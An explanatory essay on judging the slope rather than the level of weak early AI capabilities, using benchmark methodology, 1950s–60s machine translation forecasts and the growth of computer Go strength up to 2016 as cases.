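# Reading the slope of weak early AI capabilities instead of their level

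## Level, slope and how to compare them

Researchers follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A system that scores 2% on a benchmark fails nearly all of the tasks, and nobody should rely on it to do them today. But the score alone is almost no help in predicting whether its successors will still fail in two years. The best system five years ago may have scored the same, or the best system last spring may have scored a tenth as much.

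Level means how well a system performs on a task at one moment. Slope means how fast performance on a stated scale changes, per year or per unit of model size or computing power. Joel Becker of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the same two words in *Straight lines on graphs*. Becker starts from the assumption that levels differ greatly between domains while slopes are similar, but does not take it literally.

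*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case of the 2% question. It tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, for which a professional had already produced the finished work, such as 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analyses. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%. *Beyond the Hype*, a blog post from the United Nations University, presented this as a 97.5% failure rate and assured remote workers that their jobs would not disappear tomorrow, though it acknowledged that newer models were scoring higher. The 2.5% figure was correct at the time but a poor guide to scores the following July. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a Center for AI Safety update that the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to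 July 2026, gives a best score of 15.8%, by Anthropic's Fable 5, about six times the earlier best.

### Time trends and scaling trends

A time trend compares systems by release date. A scaling trend compares models of one family by their size, the amount of data they learned from, or their training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train them. A time trend mixes causes, because next year's model usually has both more compute and better methods.

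Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how capability rises both over time and with compute. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability number for each model. Among the best models at each date, that number rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimated the effect of compute from Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes built to the same recipe. Among these, ten times the compute went with a gain of about 0.39. Better methods would then account for about 0.3 a year at constant compute, though the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 because the estimate differed so much between Llama generations. The yearly trend combines the effects of compute and better methods, so it isn't enough to predict what would happen if computing budgets stopped growing.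 A forecast based only on the scaling trend would miss about half of the yearly gain.

### Floor, saturation and log-odds

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, so they have a bottom and a top. The floor is the region at the bottom of the range where weak systems score about the same even if their abilities differ. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and the far more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A time trend through those two scores would be flat and would miss the improvement between the models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, because guessing earns that much.

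A finer measure can sometimes detect improvement when levels are near zero. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On a scale that sets human professionals at 1,000, Manus rated about 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, and newer models generally ranked above older ones. An observer could therefore have seen improvement between models while every agent's level was still below 3%.

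Saturation is the region near a test's maximum score where the test cannot distinguish strong systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top scores are statistically indistinguishable and lie near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Without the second condition, a test on which all the leading models are stuck at a low score would count as saturated. Errors in the questions can put the practical maximum below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best scores over time. The curve for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, levels off at 94%, while the curve for HumanEval, a coding test, levels off at 104%, which no model can reach.

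As accuracy nears 100%, measuring it in percentages makes steady progress look like a slowdown. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) switches from percentage accuracy to the logarithm of the error rate and withdraws its author's earlier verdict that image recognition was "slowing down". If the error rate halves each year, from 8% to 4% to 2%, accuracy rises by four percentage points and then by only two.

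Log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, are a common remedy at both ends because they stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A system that solves 2 tasks in 100 has odds of 2 to 98, and the natural logarithm of 2/98 is −3.89; at 50% the log-odds are zero. The step from 2% to 4% measures 0.71 in log-odds, nearly as much as the step from 10% to 20% (0.81) and over three times the step from 10% to 12% (0.20). Benjamin Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he missed this point in early forecasts.

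There is a theoretical case for this scale too. Ho and colleagues assume that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how steeply the score rises. The log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so if capability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, while the percentage rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

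Log-odds are a poor measure for scores at or near 0%, where weak systems often score. A score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so analysts have to raise such scores slightly before they can use them, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does. The replacement value is arbitrary, but choosing 0.5% instead of 0.1% changes the log-odds from −6.9 to −5.3, which is a larger difference than that between scores of 2% and 8%.

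For a quantity with no maximum, growth is often easier to read as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double if it grows by the same factor each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a doubling time of seven months, from 2019 to 2025, for the length of software task that AI agents could complete half of the time.

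### An invented example

If three models released a year apart score 2%, 4% and 8% on the same test, a straight line through the percentages gains 3 points a year and reaches 50% 14 years after the third model. A line through the log-odds (−3.89, −3.18, −2.44) gains about 0.72 a year and reaches 50% about 3.4 years after the third model. The score also doubles every year, and if that continued, it would reach 50% in about 2.6 years and pass the maximum of 100% after another year.

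| Years after the third model | Line through percentages | Line through log-odds | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 17% | 43% | 64% |
| 4 | 20% | 61% | 128% |

Three points cannot show which line is right. The log-odds line passes closer to them, but the scores are uncertain. If the test has 240 tasks, the standard error of the middle score is about 1.3 points, so a model that scored 4% could easily have scored 5%, which would put the three scores exactly on a straight line. A fourth score would help only a little, because the straight line's prediction of 11% and the log-odds line's 15% are about two standard errors apart. A year later the predictions would be 14% and 27%, which are easy to tell apart, though 27% and 32% would still be hard to separate. Until then the choice of scale is an assumption, and it determines whether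 the estimate is 14 years or 3.4.

Real data present the same difficulty. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between systems on the new test were about 0.98 times as large as on the old one in log-odds, 1.31 times as large in raw percentages, and 1.98 times as large in logarithms of the percentages. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the spread had stayed about the same or nearly doubled.

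More data points do not always show which curve a trend follows. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fits eight curves to each of four capability measures. On three of them, including METR's task length, progress sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. However, several different accelerating curves predicted later scores well, so the precise rate remains uncertain. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to an earlier release of METR's data and finds a plateau plausible. Epoch AI's result, from the newer release, counts against an early plateau, but neither fit can rule out a later one.

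### What a projection needs

Slopes are still worth measuring. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of predicting a benchmark's next scores from its earlier ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, repeating the latest score gave 45.1% less error than averaging all past scores. In monthly forecasts, every method that modelled the trajectory did better than repeating the latest score. These predictions reach only one period ahead. Extrapolating a measured trend over years also requires several comparable measurements, a justified scale, inputs that keep growing, and a known target.

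Scores on the same benchmark are harder to compare when the test setup changes. The launch setup described on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page capped spending at $30 a project. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety raised the cap to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. These are changes in elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do), and they account for an unknown part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Missing results matter less here. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an initial figure of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects, and that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

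The marking method can also distort a slope. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the 3.3% that human evaluators had given a group of older models. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% with the automated judge but 6.25% with human evaluators. Switching from human to automated marking between those models would have made the measured slope several times too steep.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody should extend a trend line unless the score has natural units, as working hours and profits do. A 20-point gain on a test of 300 problems may reflect broad improvement in mathematics, or just one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Converting the score to log-odds doesn't solve this, because it rescales the percentage without changing which problems are on the test. This strict rule would forbid most projections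 from benchmarks, including some that later came true, but it is right that anyone who extends a trend line should have to justify the scale.

Inputs are easier to overlook because they do not appear on the graph. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues propose, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget, they estimate that 2033 is when AI will be able to complete month-long tasks half of the time, whereas the simple trend gives 2029. The model assumes that only compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems themselves speed up the research. Becker, one of Whitfill's co-authors, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that remarkable milestones may well arrive before any compute slowdown affects progress.

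A projection also needs a definite endpoint, such as fifty per cent on a fixed test, rather than a vague one like "automating remote work". Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI can take over a whole digital profession. The index leaves out tutoring, team projects and other work that depends on dealing with people. Treating early gains on it as proof that more progress of the same kind will automate remote work would be the first-step fallacy, familiar from the early history of machine translation.

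The nine cases below cover weak systems that improved quickly, early successes that observers mistook for progress towards a larger goal, and recent attempts to measure the rate of improvement directly. They come from what people remember and wrote down, which favours dramatic outcomes, so they cannot show how often a weak system becomes strong.

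## Machine translation, 1954–1966

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. The operator knew no Russian, yet the printer produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and the story made the front page of the *New York Times*. Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University had prepared the demonstration with Cuthbert Hurd and Peter Sheridan of IBM. Until then, work on machine translation had consisted of theory and simulations on paper or punched cards.

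The Georgetown-IBM system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that every entry carried numerical codes, and the rules used the codes on neighbouring entries to choose an equivalent or to swap two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or the one for "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

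Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences themselves and fitted the codes to them. Most were chemistry statements in a few fixed patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". The sample had no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Hutchins's longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, includes an example of how closely the codes fitted the sample. One Russian verb can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", because the only sample sentence with both the name and this verb was "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The program would therefore have mistranslated any sentence where the verb followed "Vladimir" and meant "constitutes".

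### The forecast

Dostert told journalists that in "five, perhaps three, years" computer translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He also expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words. This second forecast implies a slope, with the vocabulary growing 80-fold and the rules only about 17-fold. But the number of rules in a single system doesn't show how many more the next thousand words will need.

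The 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration tested the program once, on Russian sentences selected to suit it, so the result couldn't show a rate of improvement. An observer could have learned how well the method extended to other text by giving the program sentences nobody had prepared for it, then counting the failures and the new rules needed to fix them as the vocabulary doubled. Repeating this test each year on similar text would have shown a trend over time.

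The 1954 Georgetown demonstration attracted funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which worked through the National Science Foundation to give Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. Hutchins recounts that in 1956 the enlarged Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Because later Georgetown systems did not build on that coding, their results and the 1954 results do not form a single trend.

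### The box in the pen

Dostert's five years ended in January 1959. By then, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had appointed in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation, had turned against the field's main aim. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) called that aim "just a dream" for the foreseeable future.

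Bar-Hillel's example was a story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." In the example, "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader chooses the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. No dictionary or grammar gave a computer that knowledge. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for a reader who already knows the relevant facts.

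Colleagues usually replied that someone could put the facts into the machine. Bar-Hillel thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people also infer facts as they need them. Someone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a human reader would.

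Bar-Hillel had identified a type of sentence that the existing methods could not handle at all. He conceded that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But as long as they turned up sometimes, output of human quality would need a human editor, and he wanted researchers to work on the best division of labour between editor and machine. His argument did not depend on how fast systems were improving.

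Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looked impressive. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, because 12 or 13 of its words are ambiguous. A program that leaves only four words undecided, with three options each, cuts the total to about 80. It has eliminated over 99% of the possible renderings but resolved only about two-thirds of the ambiguous words. He expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, and borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that it would take little more work.

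### What the ALPAC committee measured

Over about ten years, American government agencies spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related work. In 1964 three of them commissioned an expert review from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. One member, Oettinger, was already sceptical and had agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963).

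The committee published its findings in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). For the report's main experiment, committee member John Carroll took three human and three machine translations of passages from one Russian book. He had 36 people rate sentences from them for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without telling them which came from a machine. Among the 18 raters who knew no Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". In a separate study, people who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

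Human editors could correct the output, but paying them eliminated the savings. The committee estimated that translating 11 million Russian words would cost about $400,000 with edited machine translation and $240,000 through a government service that used freelance translators. That service had some 4,000 translators under contract and needed about 300 in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

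The ALPAC report also printed some sentences from the 1954 system next to recent output from four others, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. One of the newer systems had translated a Russian phrase about cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. A trend line drawn through these samples would show a decade of decline. Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase built for a small set of sentences. The committee acknowledged that the early text was "simple, or selected", and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". But because the texts differed, the samples are no better evidence of decline than the 1954 results were of the progress others had seen in them.

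Carroll's ratings were a much better starting point, and he suggested using the same scale to track later systems as they improved. In 1966, however, each system had only one reading. The committee had measured the level of machine translation with some care and had good economic reasons for its advice, but it had not measured the slope either.

The National Academy of Sciences report recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. But Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had machine translation projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. According to the website AI Archaeology, American research in the field then stagnated for about 20 years. That left few people to repeat Carroll's ratings over time.

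### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, applied this kind of criticism to AI as a whole. He credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that an early success must eventually lead to the goal. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. The climber gets closer with every branch, and a graph of height against time would rise steadily until the climber reached the top of the tree. A well-measured slope can therefore mislead just as a single demonstration can.

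The argument is that early success on a task cannot alone show progress towards a larger goal, because such progress requires a method that can reach the goal, and early success does not show how far the method can go.

This argument works well against Dostert's forecast. The 1954 coding had a very low ceiling, which the fluent output concealed. But the argument doesn't show whether any particular method has a low ceiling, and a critic who thinks one does needs separate evidence. Bar-Hillel provided some with the pen sentence. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart point to another kind in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, where they recall signs that the computation early AI methods needed would grow exponentially as problems grew more complex. That growth is also a slope, measured against difficulty instead of time, and it can reveal a ceiling while the results on easy problems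 still look excellent.

The argument is also about a single method, whereas a time trend follows the best system at each date, whatever its method. A field can get past the limits of one method by adopting another, as later happened with programs for the board game Go. Extending a time trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving, and the first-step fallacy is no evidence either way.

### Papert's reply and computer chess

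Dreyfus claimed more than this argument supported. In 1965 he argued that AI had stagnated after early successes, that "the boundary is near", and that significant developments in whole areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for a different kind of computer. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied at length and often scornfully in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

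Papert asked how Dreyfus measured progress, and how much progress would count against his claim of stagnation. Dreyfus had inferred a flat slope from a low level. Most of the programs he discussed came from a 1963 anthology of very early work, so he had little recent performance to compare with the old. He also asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer played. And he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

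Papert added that a project may stall for four different reasons. The task may be impossible for any finite machine, or the project may lack the theory, the money or enough talented people. Only the first reason is permanent. Dreyfus had cited the slow arrival of machines that read print as a failure. Papert thought the reason was cost, because a machine had to read more cheaply than a human typist.

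Papert also disputed that a first step has value only if the same path leads to the goal. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane stayed up for only twelve seconds at Kitty Hawk, but it introduced an aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control, and later designers could build on that. This weakens the first premise of Dreyfus's argument, because a limited method can still contribute something that a better method needs. Dostert had also called his own demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", but the comparison fits it less well because his own university soon dropped the coding.

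Chess was Dreyfus's clearest misjudgement. He had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and twice told the story of a program that lost to a ten-year-old. While a later paper of his was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs, not a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, which describes a level, but he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence of a boundary that digital computers could not cross. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

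Much of Papert's evidence of steady progress consists of single events, which can't show a trend on their own. One example is the game Greenblatt's program played against a philosopher. But the program also played respectable chess in tournaments, where a program can face opponents of known strength year after year. Translation had no equivalent, and the National Academy of Sciences report complained that the government had no reliable way to measure a translation's quality.

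### How translation was achieved

Computers eventually learned to translate well, by methods unlike Dostert's. Statistical systems estimated likely translations from large collections of text that people had already translated. Neural networks, which adjust millions of numerical connections during training, then learned from similar collections, and large language models learned from text of every kind. AI Archaeology says machine translation returned to the mainstream in the 2000s with statistical systems and turned to neural networks in 2014. It describes the problem as essentially solved by the language models of the 2020s.

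The optimists of 1954 were right that computers could translate, but they were wrong about the method and expected it at least half a century too early. Their success on 60 prepared sentences gave no evidence about whether a program could learn from millions of unprepared ones.

The critics did better in the short run. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported a growing view that the field would not escape its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach", and it did need one. But he also thought it quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific text. His 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, argues against the "overestimation of statistics", but the field later advanced through statistical methods. The universal encyclopedia proved less chimerical than he thought,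 because a language model absorbs much everyday knowledge from its training text without anyone listing the facts. Given the story of Little John, a current model will normally take "pen" to mean a playpen. Such a model can settle a word's meaning from the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, but only because it has the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel said a reader needs.

Papert's record is also mixed. In a 1969 book, he and Marvin Minsky gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending simple neural networks to many layers would be "sterile", though they called the question important for research. Many-layered networks now do most machine translation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that the book contributed to researchers giving up on neural networks too early.

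Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, made the forecast closest to what happened. In a letter quoted in the National Academy of Sciences report, he agreed that current systems were useless without human editing, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. He expected advances in computers to make it economical. He wrote that researchers lacked the necessary basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would obtain it. Neither the 1954 demonstration nor the 1966 ratings could have made that timing easier to estimate.

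## Computer Go, 1990s–2016

Go players, unlike translation researchers, had a common scale for comparing weak programs with strong humans year after year. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes a 1968 program by Albert Zobrist that could just beat a beginner. When IBM's Deep Blue defeated Kasparov at chess in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

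### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have separate ranks from 1 to 9 dan, which are closer together in strength. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) explains that one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. A 5-kyu player who gets four handicap stones against a 1-kyu player should therefore win about half the time.

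Every program before AlphaGo would have lost almost every even game against a good professional, so win rates in those games would have revealed little about progress. Organisers could instead measure how far behind a program was by adding handicap stones until it started to win.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts decades of such games into ranks. It assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level of skill, that a professional rank is worth a third of a stone, and that a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½. If 1 dan is 1 on the scale, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1, a program that wins about half its games has the rank

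program's rank = opponent's rank − (n − ½)

In late 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each about amateur 6 dan, gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. One won and two lost. The formula gives 6 − 10.5 = −4.5, and the site puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

Other games from the same period suggest that Handtalk was far weaker. According to Boylston Chess Club (2008), Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, beat it in 1997 after giving it 25 stones, which implies a level of about 19 kyu by the same formula. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave it 20 stones and won. Gailly had learned its weaknesses over many games, and according to computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more. The commercial version he played may also have been weaker than the tournament version. So 6 kyu describes Handtalk's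 level against strong players who had little experience with it.

### Faster computers that did not help

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes that grew as the handicap shrank, up to more than a million dollars for winning with no handicap. When the foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, no program had won a prize for a handicap below Handtalk's 11 stones.

Processor speeds doubled about every two years in this period, which directly helped chess programs. A chess program tries out sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions, so a faster processor lets it look further ahead. This method worked badly in Go. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, against 20 in chess, and nobody had a reliable formula for scoring an unfinished position, because a stone's value depends on the stones around it. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info,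 extra processing power made little difference to Go programs. Anyone who expected Go to follow chess as computers got faster would have been wrong for those years, because the existing methods could not use the added power.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an algorithm now known as Monte Carlo tree search. It evaluates a position by playing many games from it to the end, where working out the winner is easy. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. For each move in the tree, it counts how often it has tried the move and how often it went on to win.

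The program then repeats four steps, thousands of times a second on a fast machine. It follows the tree down from the current position, choosing a move at each point. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position. It then finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides, which programmers call a playout. Finally, it adds the result to the counts for every move along the path.

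To choose moves in the first step, the program picks the one with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries it won, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant chosen by the programmer. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have had few tries. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 tries and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, the first move scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second move again. If that move keeps losing, its score falls and the program returns to the first move.

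More computing power means more playouts and better statistics, and many processors can share the work. Olivier Teytaud, a developer of the program MoGo, joked that it played no better than random with very little time and perfectly with infinite time. Shotwell (2010), in *2010 Super Computer Go*, also reports Teytaud saying that MoGo's main weakness was boards with several unfinished fights, because it could not identify which mattered most.

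Random playouts were not enough on their own. Zen, which soon became the leading program, used a lot of Go knowledge that its author had written into the playouts. David Fotland rewrote his program, Many Faces of Go, around the new search in early 2008 and tested more than 400 variations in six months, using contests of 1,000 games to see whether a change helped. Programmers were now measuring improvements too small to detect in an exhibition match.

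### The climb from 2008 to 2012

In August 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim after receiving a nine-stone handicap. A win at that handicap corresponds to a rank of about 1 kyu, but a single win only suggests a minimum, and Kim guessed that MoGo was two or maybe three dan. In November 2010 Zen beat a 4-dan professional with a six-stone handicap. On 17 March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). The four-stone win corresponds to a rank of 5.5 dan.

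From Kim's game to Takemiya's, the minimum rank rose by about 5.3 in 3.6 years, or 1.5 a year. Better hardware cannot explain the rise, because MoGo needed a supercomputer for its win and Zen ran on four PCs. But the matches were exhibitions, and the British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took them.

Internet servers provided a steadier measure, because they calculate ranks from many games against ordinary members. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. This rise of about 1.3 dan a year is close to the rate from the handicap games.

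### What people predicted

Most of the well-known forecasts used none of these numbers. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a July 1997 *New York Times* article suggesting it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. At the time, Handtalk was at about 6 kyu and had no obvious route to improvement.

David Levy, a chess master, had a good record of forecasting how well computers would play games. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat the world chess champion in 1997. Since the mid-1990s he had been saying that Go programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written just before the Lee Sedol match, Levy gave two reasons: Go has too many possible moves, and experts cannot explain why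 one position is better than another, so programmers cannot copy their knowledge.

Both were good reasons to doubt the methods of the 1990s. Monte Carlo tree search weakened the second reason in 2006 by letting a program judge a position without an expert's explanation. Levy could have revised his date when programs began gaining more than a rank a year, but he kept to 2035 until AlphaGo beat a professional. "Well, I was wrong," he wrote, and attributed the mistake to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up Go.

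In 1997 John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 or 2 dan, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010 and won the bet. In January 2012 he lost a rerun against Zen 3–1. The first result gave little indication of how long his advantage would last, and Zen's rank on KGS had already passed his own.

A few people did extrapolate. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend as it stood in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Miles Brundage, a researcher who follows AI progress, cites this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (28 February 2016) and links it to a document on supercomputer Go on the American Go Association's website. The document is probably Peter Shotwell's time line of the subject. *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (Laird,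 2011) announced an update to that time line in October 2011. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Brundage found that his own predictions were most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Zen's main rival Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that superhuman Go might take another ten years. He knew the programs as well as anyone, and by then they had stopped improving. In January 2015 Brundage put the same question to Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said five years at most.

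### Working the projection

An observer in 2012 could have repeated Yamashita's exercise with Zen's four ranks. The best-fitting straight line rises 1.3 ranks a year and reaches 9 dan, roughly top professional strength, around 2015. But a line from Handtalk's 6 kyu in 1997 to Zen's 1 dan in 2009 rises only six ranks in 12 years, and at that rate programs would not have reached 9 dan until 2025.

| Period measured | Ranks gained per year | Line reaches 9 dan |
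|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009, Handtalk to Zen | 0.5 | 2025 |
| 1997–2012, Handtalk to Zen | 0.7 | 2018 |
| 2009–2012, Zen only | 1.3 | 2015 |
| 2009–2015, Zen only | 0.75 | about 2020 |

The last row uses 5.5 dan for 2015. The other rows use only what people knew by 2012, and their dates are up to ten years apart.

In 2012, forecasters had good reason to prefer the recent period, because it was publicly known that the method had changed in 2006 and that the new one could use faster processors. A trend line starting in 1997 averages in the years before that change. Still, anyone looking for a steep stretch of a graph will usually find one, and four ranks for one program are little evidence for a forecast.

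The slow projection also depends on a doubtful starting point. If Handtalk was really about 19 kyu, as Kim's 25-stone win suggests, then programs gained 1.6 ranks a year from 1997 to 2009, and the line reaches 9 dan in 2014. computer-go.info leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, and a stone is probably not worth the same in such lopsided games. But if opponents who knew Handtalk's weaknesses could beat it at such a large handicap, the true slope before 2009 may have been much steeper than 0.5 ranks a year.

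Sources disagree even about Zen's rank in 2012, which the British Go Association gives as 6 dan, not 5. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), a Go forum thread, explains that the 6-dan version played at 15 seconds a move, which suits computers because people make more mistakes in a hurry. A version playing slower games had reached 5 dan that January. *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (yoyoma, 2010) dates 3 dan in fast games to August 2010. Zen reached 6 dan in fast games in March 2012, a gain of 1.9 ranks a year. At that rate, it would have reached 9 dan in late 2013.

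Some players thought both ranks were too generous. One commenter on *Computers are very good at the game of Go* guessed that Zen would be about 3 dan in European tournaments, where games are longer, and a European 3-dan player agreed. If Zen had started at 3 dan and gained 1.3 dan a year, it would have reached 9 dan in late 2016. Using a different starting rank changes the date by a year or two in either direction, much less than choosing a different period does.

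### The slowdown

The climb stopped after March 2012. In the yoyoma thread, 27 people voted on how long it would take a program to hold 7 dan on KGS. Twenty-two expected it within two years, and nobody chose three to five years. A version of Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, after three years and ten months.

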